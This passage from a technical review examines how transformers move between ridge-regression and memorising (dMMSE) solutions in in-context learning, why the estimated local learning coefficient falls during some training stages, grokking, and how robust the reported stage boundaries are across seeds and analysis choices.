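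1. Take 512 sequences from the first task, which all the finite-M models trained on.
2. At each of 2,203 checkpoints per model, record the 16 predictions for every sequence. This gives one point with 8,192 coordinates.
3. Apply PCA to the points from all the models together.
4. Plot each model's path over training along the leading directions.
5. Calculate what ridge and dMMSE would predict for the same sequences, and add them to the plot.

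The PCA in step 3 used no information about ridge or dMMSE, but its second direction corresponded to the difference between them. Along this direction, low-M models went straight to dMMSE and high-M models went straight to ridge. Models with intermediate M bent towards ridge on the way to dMMSE, and the bend grew with M. The third to fifth predictions in each sequence contributed most to the second direction. This makes sense because a few examples can identify a task from a short list but can't determine eight unknown coefficients.

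The first direction mostly follows the loss on the first task, and so indicates how far training has progressed.

These plots can mislead. PCA turns even a high-dimensional random walk into smooth curves with turning points, because the walk's leading components are cosine waves of increasing frequency. Plotting one wave against another gives a looping Lissajous curve that looks like a change of direction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the bend towards ridge as meaningful only because the loss on new tasks changes direction at the same time. The shape of the paths also depends on the choice of checkpoints, and changed noticeably when they used only evenly spaced ones. The two main directions account for 27.5% of the variation, so most of the differences between checkpoints don't appear in the plot.

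Measuring the distance between the models' predictions and those of the two ideal methods leads to the same conclusion without PCA. Intermediate-M models are close to ridge at their critical times and close to dMMSE at the end of training. PCA is useful mainly because it finds the contrast between the two methods even though nobody specifies that contrast in advance.

### Loss against complexity

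Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern with the free energy formula, in which a lower LLC matters more when there is little data and a lower loss matters more as the amount of data grows. They treat training steps as loosely equivalent to data and distinguish three cases.

| Task diversity | dMMSE compared with ridge | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Straight to dMMSE |
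| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Towards ridge, then to dMMSE |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | To ridge, with no switch during the run |

The switch should come later as M grows, because the loss advantage of dMMSE shrinks and its LLC should rise as the weights have to encode more tasks. In the earlier worked example, a loss difference of 0.01 and an LLC difference of 30 put the switch at about 31,000 samples. Halving the loss difference and doubling the LLC difference would move it to about 142,000.

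To test this account, Carroll and colleagues compared the losses of the two ideal methods and confirmed that the gap shrinks as M grows. An ideal method has no weights and therefore no LLC, so they estimated LLCs from the fully trained transformers instead. They took the LLC of dMMSE at low M from the models that ended at dMMSE, and the LLC of ridge from the models that ended at ridge. As expected, the estimated LLC of dMMSE rose with M, and it crossed the ridge value at about the task diversity where transient ridge begins.

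Above M = 32, however, the estimate unexpectedly levelled off. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may only approximate dMMSE, so that their weights encode less than the full solution would require. Whatever the cause, the estimates don't support rising complexity as a reason why the switch comes later at M = 128 than at M = 32. The shrinking loss advantage would have to account for the whole delay.

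The test has other gaps. The formula applies only if both solutions are local minima of the same loss, but the loss depends on the list of tasks. The ridge estimate comes from models trained on long lists, and nobody has shown that the loss for 16 tasks has a minimum at ridge. A model trained on 16 tasks may only pass near ridge. The LLC of dMMSE at high M is also unknown, because no model reached dMMSE there. The dMMSE estimates come from the end of the low-M runs, where the sampling chains had not fully converged.

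The crossing still supports the account's qualitative claim about which solution is more complex, since the estimates could have had the opposite order. Carroll and colleagues don't use the estimates to predict any critical time.

### The LLC during training

If a model moves from a simpler solution to a more complex one, its estimated LLC should rise when it switches. Carroll and colleagues looked for this rise by estimating the LLC throughout training. For some of the lower intermediate values of M, the estimate spiked around the critical time. For larger intermediate values, the spike was weaker or missing, although the estimate generally stayed above that of the M = ∞ model.

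The missing spikes don't rule out a move to a more complex solution. The estimated LLC of every model fell later in training, and at larger M the critical time came near or during this decline. A simultaneous fall from another cause could therefore hide a rise caused by memorisation. Comparing fully trained models has the same problem, because their final LLCs also reflect everything that happened after the switch.

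The change from ridge to dMMSE makes a model much worse on new tasks, but at larger M it does not show clearly in the estimated LLC. A researcher who divided such a run into stages at the LLC plateaus might therefore place the entire change inside a stage in which the model appears to be simplifying.

### Complexity or learning speed?

A general method could also appear first because it is quicker to learn. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) developed this idea with a one-layer transformer in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Each sequence contained 100 labelled items, followed by one of those items again without its label. The items came from a fixed set of K labelled items, so the model could either look up the label in the sequence or recall it from its weights.

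In Nguyen and Reddy's account, the attention layer learns to look labels up while the MLP memorises them, largely independently. Each learns from whatever error the other leaves, so they compete. If the MLP memorises the labels first, little error remains to train the attention layer, and the model never learns to look them up. The time needed to learn the lookup method grows in proportion to the sequence length N, and the time needed to memorise K items grows as K^0.7. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold for K that rises as N^1.43, and in experiments they measured an exponent of 1.41. The threshold was about 10,000 items at N = 100, but the MLP could memorise 50,000, so limited capacity can't explain why the model learned the lookup method first.

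Their explanation for why the general method later disappears doesn't carry over directly to regression. In their task, memorisation slows drastically but continues once the model can look labels up. The lookup method then fades only if regularisation keeps pushing the attention weights towards zero, and Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay for regression. But looking up a label in the first task already gives the right answer, so memorising it brings almost no benefit. In regression, ridge leaves errors that dMMSE can remove, so continued memorisation still lowers the loss. A race followed by slow improvement could therefore produce transient ridge without weight decay.

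Gibson and colleagues tested the race between the general method and memorisation by changing how fast their transformers learned each one. Transformers trained on fewer than about 94 Markov chains memorise them without first learning the general method, which is based on induction heads. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention, which the general method depends on, roughly doubled this threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain each sequence came from, raised the threshold about tenfold.

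The first of these interventions is the strongest evidence here against a purely complexity-based account. It changed how fast some of the weights learned, but not the architecture or the loss function. The two solutions therefore kept the same losses and LLCs, but which one the model learned changed. Complexity may still matter indirectly, if solutions with a lower LLC also tend to be quicker to reach. Researchers could separate the effects of complexity and learning speed in regression by slowing the learning of one part of the network and checking whether transient ridge occurs over a different range of M.

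With 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues found that runs from different random starts either developed the general method early or never did, with few cases in between. In regression, by contrast, transient ridge appears gradually as M increases, starting with the partial dips at M = 6 and 8. But Carroll and colleagues have only one run per value of M, so they can't show how much the outcome depends on the starting weights.

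### Accuracy on rare data

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation based on accuracy alone. In its theoretical model, a gate chooses for each input between a predictor that uses the context and one that uses memorised labels. The memorising predictor is unreliable for inputs it has rarely seen, but its error keeps falling as it sees more data. The context-based predictor's error can't fall below a certain level, because some examples in the context are irrelevant and attention can't ignore them completely. So the context-based predictor is more accurate at first and less accurate later.

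They use bounds on regret to show that a model can learn this choice through ordinary training. Regret is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of examples, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed predictor. In experiments with small transformers, in-context learning disappeared sooner for common classes than for rare ones, as the account predicts. It persisted when the inputs were so noisy that memorised labels remained unreliable.

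The same group also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion weights, to memorise where eight people live. When a prompt gave a different city for one of them, the fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the memorised city, whereas the original model had always answered with the city in the prompt.

A shortage of data is unlikely to explain transient ridge, however. By its critical time, the model with 16 tasks had seen about 164,000 sequences per task, each with 16 examples. A statistician who knew which sequences shared a task could estimate each of the task's coefficients to within about 0.0002. If the memorising method was still less accurate at that point, it must have been because training was slow to store the information in the weights, which makes the account similar to the one based on learning speed.

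### Competition and shared parts

In these accounts, the general and memorising methods compete, and both can be present in a network. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, measured such a mixture in transformers trained on sets of Markov chains. Of the four methods they considered, two predict directly from the sequence, using either single-token or token-pair frequencies, and two use the same frequencies to work out which training chains the sequence resembles.

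At each checkpoint, the researchers found the weighted average of the four methods that best matched the model's predictions on training chains, then used the same weights to predict its performance on new chains. With 64 training chains, the weights correctly predicted that performance would improve suddenly and then slowly decline, as the model moved from using token-pair frequencies in the sequence to using memorised chains. The loss on training chains changed smoothly throughout, so it gave little sign of this shift.

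This is good evidence that a gradual shift in the mixture causes the decline on new tasks. It doesn't explain why one method gains weight at a particular time, since the weights are fitted separately at each checkpoint. Park and colleagues also found that a model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains for the general token-pair method to appear. They conclude that wider models memorise faster.

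Competing methods may also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to label images of handwritten characters. Each input showed two labelled characters, then a third character from the same class as one of them. The model first copied the matching character's label. Later it relied on a hybrid strategy, in which it had memorised the label for each class but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the input.

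Both strategies use the same second layer, which copies a label from the input to the output. The first layer changes: its heads attend to the previous token at first and later to their own position. To show this, Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer at every checkpoint with the one from the end of training. After an initial flat period, the model's behaviour over training was nearly the same as without the replacement, including the switch between strategies.

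The researchers conclude that the final, hybrid strategy helps the temporary one, in-context learning, to emerge. In their setup, in-context learning doesn't develop quickly on its own, but the hybrid strategy slowly builds the second layer that in-context learning needs. This would explain why the general method appears and then gives way differently from an account based on complexity or speed alone. When the researchers used the same image for the third character and its match in the input, the hybrid strategy no longer had an advantage, and in-context learning persisted.

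Nobody has reported whether ridge and dMMSE share parts in this way. Swapping layers between the checkpoint at the critical time and the one at the end of training would test this directly. If ridge and dMMSE turned out to share a layer, it would be misleading to picture them as separate places in weight space with separate LLCs.

### A model with three fitted numbers

The account closest to Carroll and colleagues' comes from cognitive science. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best response to the data under certain limits. They assume that a transformer's predictions are a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising method, and that the weights are the probabilities an ideal learner would assign to them. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of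 memorising is

c · N^(1−a) · ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the loss is for memorising than for general regression, and ΔK is how much more complex memorising is. Each method's complexity is measured by writing it as a program, including the list of tasks if it needs one, and compressing the files as far as possible. Fitting the formula to the transformer's predictions gives c, a and the power to which each complexity is raised before subtracting.

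With these three numbers, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in predictions on linear regression. It also worked well on two other problems, and it held for combinations of training time and task diversity that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. This result is much more precise than Carroll and colleagues' qualitative comparison. But the fitted complexity penalty fell as the MLP became wider, so the penalty on a method depends on the network as well as on the method's compressed file size. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that a measure that depends on the architecture, such as the LLC, could improve the account.

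The two formulas also imply different timing. In the free energy formula, doubling the ratio of the complexity difference to the loss difference slightly more than doubles the sample size at the switch, for example from 31,000 to about 67,000. In the rational-analysis formula, the effect depends on a, and with a = 0.5 the switch would take four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, but their main test used a simpler problem, estimating the mix of colours in an urn from a series of draws.

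The critical times in regression can't settle the matter. As the number of tasks M increases eightfold, from 16 to 128, the critical time grows less than eightfold if we count steps, but about 33-fold if we add up the learning rate over those steps. Critical time also marks when a model starts to move away from ridge, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues measure when it is halfway between the two methods.

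### Why does the switch stop at high M?

According to the free energy formula, a solution with lower loss should always be preferred eventually, however complex it is. Yet models trained on 362 or more tasks were still close to ridge regression after 150,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations but reach no firm conclusion.

The simplest explanation is that training was too short. If a model needs about 120,000 sequences per task, one with 512 tasks should start to switch at around step 60,000, well within the run. It didn't, so for this explanation to hold, the process would have to slow down sharply above 256 tasks. Gibson and colleagues found such a slowdown with Markov chains. The general method's duration grew so fast with the number of chains that it would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate extrapolation, based on the share of chains that the models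 memorised, put the limit at about 5,000.

They attribute this limit to capacity. In a simplified network, one MLP encoded pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a second turned the average of these codes into a prediction. With one fewer hidden layer in the second MLP, memorising stopped being worthwhile at a tenth as many chains, while adding a layer to the first made almost no difference. The difficulty was therefore in using the memorised information rather than in recognising which chain a sequence came from.

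The regression models should have ample room to store their tasks, since 256 tasks of eight numbers each come to only 2,048 numbers. Using the stored tasks to make dMMSE predictions may be harder. Carroll and colleagues found lower thresholds when they cut the width from 512 to 128, which suggests that capacity plays some part. But the effect was slight, and they didn't vary MLP depth, which mattered most in the Markov-chain network.

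Wurgaft and colleagues question whether there is a fixed limit. In their experiments, models trained on many tasks kept moving slowly towards the memorising method, contrary to an earlier claim by Raventós and colleagues that such models only get closer to the general one. Carroll and colleagues' critical times may reflect the same drift. With 362, 512 and 724 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900, before training ended, although small fluctuations in an almost flat curve could produce the same result.

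The last possibility is that the models lose the ability to change. The threshold in M is roughly where the critical time reaches the late decline in the estimated LLC. In the earlier regression transformer, many weights shrank to almost zero during a similar decline, which could make it harder for a network to learn a new solution. If this stops the switch, preventing the weights from shrinking should allow models with more than 362 tasks to memorise them.

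## Why does estimated complexity fall during some stages?

The estimated LLC falls when random changes to the weights raise the loss less than before. In the regression transformer, this probably happens because many weights shrink towards zero, which is called collapse, and other weights that act through them lose their effect. But nobody has shown by experiment that collapse causes the fall, and the smaller falls in the language models have no established explanation.

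| Model | Steps | Change in estimated LLC | Share of the earlier rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model, LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | 3% |
| One-layer language model | about 400–900 | Falls (no number given) | – |
| Regression transformer, LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | 7% |
| Regression transformer, LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | 26% |

In the regression transformer, estimated complexity falls during LR3 and LR4 by a third of the amount it rose during LR1 and LR2, while the loss keeps improving slightly. In the language model, the fall during LM3 is so small that it may not exceed the sampling noise.

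### What collapses in the regression transformer

The weights collapse most clearly at the output. The final layer normalization multiplies each of the vector's 64 coordinates by a learned weight. The unembedding, a linear map, then multiplies each coordinate by another weight and adds the results to give the prediction. Hoogland and colleagues found that a large fraction of these weights go to zero in LR3 and LR4, so the prediction ends up depending on only a handful of coordinates. In LR4, the collapse spreads to earlier layer normalizations, especially the one before the first attention layer.

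The embedding, which turns the five numbers in each token into a 64-dimensional vector, comes to make less use of one of its five possible independent directions. That direction already accounted for only about 3% of the vectors' variance at the start of LR2, compared with about 24% for each of the others, and its share had halved by the end of training. The model therefore represents inputs and answers in nearly the same four directions. The position vectors also come to use fewer directions, from the second half of LR2 into LR3.

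Several attention heads also come to attend to the same positions, such as the previous token or the earlier answers, whatever the input contains.

The embedding and attention changes start during LR2, while the estimated LLC is still rising. The rise slows around when the embedding starts to collapse, as we would expect if collapse lowered the LLC while learning raised it. The largest changes at the output come later, during the stages when the estimate falls.

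The regression transformer had no weight decay, so no explicit penalty pushed its weights towards zero. Hoogland and colleagues call the collapse of the layer normalization weights an example of implicit regularization, meaning that the optimizer or the architecture biases training towards simpler solutions. They don't identify which of the two is responsible, or how it works.

### How a lost direction frees weights

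Hoogland and colleagues explain how collapse could lower the LLC by counting weights. Suppose a linear map T₁ produces vectors, and a second map T₂ turns them into D₃ outputs. The rank of T₁ is the number of independent directions its vectors can take. If the rank is r, T₂ affects the result only through what it does to those r directions. This takes D₃ numbers per direction, or D₃·r in total. If the rank drops to r′, then D₃(r − r′) of these numbers stop mattering. Each contributed up to 1/2 to the LLC, so the change is

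Δλ = −D₃(r − r′)/2

With D₃ = 64, losing one direction lowers the LLC by 32. By this rule, losing fewer than two directions would explain the whole fall in LR3 and LR4.

Some experimental evidence supports the link between rank and the LLC. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained linear networks that pass a 100-dimensional input through a layer of r dimensions and back to 100. The theoretical LLC of such a network is r(200 − r)/2. Across 20 values of r, the estimates followed a curve of this shape, but the curve's two main coefficients were 13% and 14% too small.

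The same formula shows that the drop in the theoretical LLC from losing a direction depends on the rank. Going from rank 2 to rank 1 lowers it by 98.5, but going from 100 to 99 lowers it by only 0.5. Hoogland and colleagues' rule would give 50 in both cases. The rule treats T₁ as fixed, but T₁'s weights can also vary, and a change in T₁ could cancel a change in T₂, so some of the weights in T₂ were redundant from the start.

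A collapse can also leave the LLC unchanged, as in the two-weight network from the first section, which turns x into w₁·w₂·x. If the correct output is x, only the product of the weights matters, and the LLC is 1/2. If the correct output is zero and w₁ has collapsed to zero, w₂ can take any value. But w₁ now has to stay at zero, whereas before the collapse it could vary as long as w₂ compensated. The LLC is therefore still 1/2, although according to the rule it should have fallen to zero.

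This matters for the collapse at the output because each layer normalization weight multiplies an unembedding weight in this way. Even if both weights in a pair fall to zero, the pair's own contribution to the theoretical LLC may stay the same.

The argument for attention has a different problem, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that a head that always ignores some position makes part of its weights irrelevant, but those weights still matter as long as the head attends somewhere. A fixed attention pattern could instead make the loss less sensitive to the query and key weights, which determine where the head attends. When nearly all the attention goes to one position, small changes in these weights hardly alter the pattern. This effect would be limited, however, because each head uses the same query and key weights at the x positions,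 where the patterns remained much less concentrated.

### Partial collapse and the estimate

Real weights shrink without reaching exactly zero, and the theoretical LLC distinguishes sharply between small weights and zero weights. A loss of 0.0001·w² is almost flat, but w still contributes 1/2 to the LLC because the loss is quadratic. Hoogland and colleagues expect that weights below some threshold count as zero in practice, but they don't know what the threshold is.

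The sampler's estimate falls gradually as a direction in the embedding weakens. Suppose that 64 weights read from the embedding's weakest direction, and that each has a curvature of 1 at first. Halving the variance in that direction halves the curvature. By the formula for the tethered sampler in the first section, the combined contribution of these weights would fall by 3.8, from 26.7 to 22.9. If the direction disappeared completely, the drop would be 26.7 by the same formula and 32 by the counting rule.

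Applied literally, the rule also predicts much larger falls than those observed. Each coordinate that enters the first attention layer is multiplied by 192 query, key and value weights. If two of the 64 coordinates vanished there, the rule would predict a fall of 192 in the LLC, which is more than the estimate had risen in LR1 and LR2 combined. Most of those weights must therefore have contributed very little to the estimate before the collapse.

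The estimate can also fall when the theoretical LLC doesn't change. For example, the two-weight network has a theoretical LLC of 0.5 both when the correct output is x and both weights are 1, and when the correct output is zero and both weights are 0. With squared error, inputs of variance 1 and the sampler settings used for the regression transformer, the estimated LLC is about 0.48 in the first case and about 0.13 in the second. The loss is much flatter around the second solution, so the tether stops the sampler before it reaches weights where the loss is much higher.

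Collapse could therefore explain much of the measured fall without making the network more degenerate in the theory's sense. Curvature measurements don't settle whether this happened. The Hessian's trace (the total curvature) and largest eigenvalue fell along with the estimated LLC early in LR3, but from about step 120,000 they rose while the estimate kept falling. However, these two measures mainly reflect the sharpest directions, so many moderately curved directions could have flattened during that rise.

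A direct test would be to fix the layer normalization weights at 1 throughout training and see whether the estimate still falls. Hoogland and colleagues leave causal tests to future work and note that other changes may also have contributed to the fall.

### LM3 and the one-layer language model

Hoogland and colleagues only conjecture about why estimated complexity falls during LM3, saying it "may be related to interaction between heads". They suggest studying this further by working out what the heads compute.

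The way the induction circuit forms is compatible with this conjecture, because the future induction heads come to read mainly from the two previous-token heads. If several first-layer heads had been doing overlapping work, concentrating it in these two could make the others less important to the loss. But the same narrowing continues in LM4, when the estimate rises by 8.62, so the conjecture holds only if the new induction heads add more complexity in that stage than the narrowing removes.

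The one-layer model has no connections between layers, so they can't explain its fall in estimated complexity. Heads in the same layer could still affect one another, since the model adds their outputs together. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the falls in both models come just before a noticeable bump in the loss curve, but don't show that the two falls have the same cause.

Weight decay is another possible explanation. The language models were trained with a weight decay of 0.05, so the optimizer kept shrinking weights that did little to lower the loss. Training a language model without weight decay would show whether the fall during LM3 depends on it.

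### Heads that divide the work

A smaller model shows more clearly how heads might interact. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer, attention-only transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model reads the unsorted list, a separator and the sorted numbers so far, then predicts the next number. If the last sorted number is 10, and 12 and 15 remain, it should predict 12. To do this, its heads attend most strongly to the smallest number above the last sorted one and copy it to the output.

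The model learned to sort within about a hundred steps, and the estimated LLC rose quickly. For a while, both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers and the estimate stayed fairly level. The estimate then fell as the heads divided the numbers between them, each copying only its own ranges. The loss on ordinary lists also fell a little further.

Urdshals and Urdshals interpret the division as a simpler solution than having two heads do the same job. The division also appeared without weight decay, though less cleanly, and the estimate still fell. This is evidence for the conjecture about LM3, because it shows that the estimate can fall while heads reorganise in an attention-only model.

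Other versions of the experiment show that specialisation can't be the only cause of the falls. A model with a single head also showed a slight fall, although it had no other head to share the numbers with. Specialisation also doesn't always produce a fall. In a three-head model, the third head later switched from copying numbers to suppressing the copying done by the others, but the estimate did not visibly change.

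When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7, the final complexity estimate was considerably lower than in the original model. One head copied fewer and fewer numbers until it suppressed copying across the whole range, while the other head copied everything. Removing the suppressing head's contribution at that point left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly, so the copying head was doing nearly all the sorting.

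The two final estimates used different localization strengths, 32 for the narrow-gap model and 56 for the original. A weaker pull towards the checkpoint normally gives a higher estimate, so this difference can't explain why the narrow-gap model's estimate was lower. But the estimates also used different data, which makes an exact comparison difficult.

The narrow-gap model got worse at sorting lists with wider gaps as its LLC estimate fell. The regression transformer got worse on unusually large inputs during LR3. In both cases, the network became simpler as measured by the LLC and more specialised to its training data.

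The sorting experiments also give reason to be cautious about using rank to explain a fall, because rank can drop well before the estimated LLC does. Urdshals and Urdshals tracked the combined rank of the matrices that determine where the heads attend and what they copy. In a two-head model without layer normalization, weight decay reduced this rank sharply while the model was still only 20% accurate. The estimated LLC began to fall later, when the heads divided the numbers between them.

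The main experiments mostly used one run per setting. Three random seeds for the original two-head model gave the same overall result, with small differences in how many ranges the heads formed.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training data long before it generalises. If the general solution is simpler than the memorised one, the estimated LLC should decrease as the network goes from memorising to generalising. Cullen and colleagues tested this on modular addition, where the network receives two numbers from 0 to 52 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 53. The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squared its input, and it trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs.

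Across 100 random seeds, accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached its maximum. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new pairs increased sharply, and it kept falling after that accuracy had levelled off. The estimate used only the training pairs, so it contained no direct information about the network's performance on new pairs.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the theoretical LLC in terms of the modulus p and the number of hidden units K.

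| Solution | Formula | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| General, typical case | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The memorising formulas assume that the hidden units keep their random starting weights and only the output weights change. Each of the p outputs is then a weighted sum of hidden features, and the number of features that matter lies between 2p − 1 and K.

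In the general solution, the hidden units learn too. Each has 2p input weights and p output weights, but doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged. This removes one effective weight per unit, leaving 3p − 1.

With these values, the general solution is about three times as complex as the upper bound for the memorising one, whereas the grokking account requires the general solution to be less complex. Cullen and colleagues note that the general solution would have a lower LLC if it effectively used fewer distinct units. It could use at most 343 of the 1,024 to fall below the memorising solution's upper bound, and at most 35 to fall below the lower bound.

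This explanation has to fit the experimental finding that the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units. Wider networks therefore didn't simply settle on the same small solution and leave the extra units idle. A network could still use only a fixed fraction of its units, as long as that fraction was below about a third.

The formulas are also hard to compare with each other or with the estimates. In the memorising formulas, the hidden weights are fixed, but the sampler moves them. The formula for the general solution gives 161,792 quadratic directions at this size, but the loss depends on only 148,877 outputs (53 for each of 2,809 pairs). At an exact solution, a squared-error loss can't have more quadratic directions than outputs, so the formula can't be exact here. The evidence that complexity falls during grokking therefore comes from the measured curves, and the formulas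 don't independently predict it.

Memorisation isn't always the more complex solution. Lakkapragada mentions a sine-wave fitting test in which a wide network that memorised the data had a lower estimated LLC than a linear model that generalised. The two models had different architectures, so the test doesn't show what would happen if one network moved between memorising and generalising.

A fall in the LLC accompanied better performance on new data in modular addition, but worse performance on unusual data in sorting and regression. These results are compatible. In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner's expected prediction error on new data from the training distribution exceeds the unavoidable error by roughly λ/n. This relationship isn't guaranteed to hold for lists with wider gaps or inputs several times larger than usual.

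### Why would training find the complex solution first?

The free energy formula favours the simpler of two solutions with the same loss, but it doesn't explain why the network reached the more complex one first.

In LR4, the loss falls by 0.05 and the estimated LLC by 44.1. If we treat the start and end of the stage as two solutions, the later one's free energy is lower by 0.05·n + 44.1 log n. This difference is positive at every sample size above 1, so an ideal Bayesian learner would prefer the later solution throughout and never switch to it from the earlier one.

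The terms the formula omits could change this for small samples. For example, the prior might make the simpler solution improbable, as it did for the 6-gon in Chen and colleagues' autoencoder. But the difference grows with n, so these terms would have to be large to keep the posterior at the earlier solution for long.

Theories of how gradient descent learns don't explain the falls either. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training moves between saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Deep linear networks learn this way, adding directions to their approximation of the data one after another, so the theory predicts rising complexity. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical explanation of the falls an open problem.

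The most plausible explanation is that training reaches a complex solution first because it is easier to find from a random start, and simplifies it afterwards. In Larsson's analysis of noisy gradient descent, noise makes the weights drift towards settings with lower LLCs while the loss stays at zero, which suggests how the simplification might work. The regression transformer differs in that it was trained with Adam, its loss never reached zero, and it was still improving slightly as it simplified.

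Even if this explanation is correct, the free energies of the two solutions may not determine when the simplification happens. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on modular addition with p = 53, of which 168 grokked. The change in free energy between memorising and generalising was only weakly related to how long the transition took. Chemistry inspired the test; there, the speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier between the starting materials and the products. Lakkapragada didn't measure the barrier between the two solutions, but suggests finding a way to estimate it.

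For the regression transformer, the learning rate offers a more practical test. Noise from small training batches has a larger effect when the learning rate is high. In this run, the learning rate peaked at step 250,000, during LR4, and the estimate fell about 60% faster per step in LR4 than in LR3. This fits the noise explanation, but a higher learning rate also speeds up every other change in the weights. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would help separate these effects, because larger batches reduce the noise without making each step larger.

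## Do the same stages appear in other runs and under other ways of drawing boundaries?

Hoogland and colleagues trained each transformer with five random seeds and found the same stages in every run, LM1 to LM4 for the language model and LR1 to LR5 for the regression model. However, changing the settings of the plateau procedure can add or remove boundaries, and measures other than the LLC put boundaries in different places.

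### Repeat runs

Runs with different seeds had different starting weights and batch orders but the same architecture, data source and learning rate, so they only test whether the stages depend on chance.

The language-model runs differ most late in training. In three of the five, the procedure splits LM5 in two. This could reflect real differences between the runs, or it could be noise. Hoogland and colleagues used fewer sampling chains for the additional language-model runs, which reduced the compute for the LLC estimates to about 2 TPU hours per run but made them less precise.

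The regression runs agree more closely. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in the first version of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* that the positions of the boundaries "vary slightly between runs" while their order stays the same. They don't list the boundaries for each run, so the size of this variation is unclear. The main regression run is one of the five, which leaves four repeats. Even if only half of all runs with these settings had the five stages, all four repeats would show them about one time in 16.

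The repeated runs matter most for LR5, where the estimated LLC rises by only 3.56. Estimates for the same checkpoint vary across sampling seeds with an average standard deviation of 4.2, so a rise this small in a single run would be weak evidence for a separate stage. Finding it in five runs makes noise a less likely explanation.

Hoogland and colleagues write in their appendix that the regression models start from the same initialization but have different sets of tasks, which seems to conflict with their account of the seeds. The statement probably describes the models they trained on fixed lists of tasks. If it also applied to the five seeds, the regression runs would be less independent than they appear.

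A more important limit is that Hoogland and colleagues analysed behaviour and internal structure in detail for only one main run per setting. The repeats show that the LLC curve keeps its shape, but they don't show that induction heads form in LM4 every time or that the layer normalization weights always collapse in LR3 and LR4. Some details do vary. Other regression runs contain attention heads in which each position attends to itself, which the paper doesn't list among the clearly identifiable heads of the main run.

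Changing the architecture disturbs the pattern more than changing the seed, since the one-layer language model has an extra plateau at about step 400.

### Choices that move a boundary

Hoogland and colleagues name four choices that affect where the boundaries fall: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to measure the slope against the training step or its logarithm, and how flat a plateau must be. They don't give the values they used for smoothing or flatness in their description of the procedure.

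A made-up curve shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose the estimated LLC is 50 + 2v + v³, where v = ln(t/1,000) and t is the training step. The curve's slope with respect to ln t is then 2 + 3v².

| Step | Estimated LLC | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 38 | 14 |
| 368 | 47 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2 |
| 2,718 | 53 | 5 |
| 7,389 | 62 | 14 |

The curve rises throughout, but most slowly at step 1,000, where the slope is 2. For the same network and estimates, the procedure puts a boundary there if the tolerance is 2.5, which divides the run into two stages, but finds no boundary if the tolerance is 1.5, which leaves the whole run as one stage.

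Smoothing can remove the same boundary. If we replace each point on the curve with the average over a window from about a third of its step number to about three times it (one unit of v on either side), the lowest slope rises from 2 to 3, so we find no boundary with a tolerance of 2.5. Hoogland and colleagues smooth with a Gaussian process, which is more complicated, but heavy smoothing has a similar effect there.

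The boundary can move depending on whether we measure the slope against the training step or its logarithm. This curve is locally flattest at about step 1,530 when measured against the step, and at step 1,000 when measured against the logarithm. If we change the term 2v to 4v, the slope per step keeps falling through this part of the curve and has no local minimum, so the procedure would find no boundary at any tolerance. The slope against the logarithm would still have a clear minimum at step 1,000.

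These problems affect four of the eight boundaries, where the estimate slows without changing direction (steps 900 and 17,000 in the language model, 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression transformer). The other four are peaks or troughs, so only smoothing and checkpoint spacing can affect them. Smoothing can remove a peak and a trough together if they are close enough. LM3 is the stage most easily lost this way, because the step number increases by only 31% from its start to its end and the estimate falls by only 1.57. With enough smoothing, LM2, LM3 and LM4 would become one continuous rise.

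Detecting LM3 also depends on closely spaced checkpoints. The stage lasts 2,000 steps, so the 100-step spacing used in most of the language-model analysis puts about 20 checkpoints inside it. With checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, like those late in the regression run, the procedure could miss it.

Neither the first nor the final version of the paper reports a sweep over the four choices. In the closest test, which appears only in the first version, Hoogland and colleagues loosened just the tolerance for the regression transformer and found four more candidate boundaries, doubling the total. They didn't report what happened with a stricter tolerance or different smoothing.

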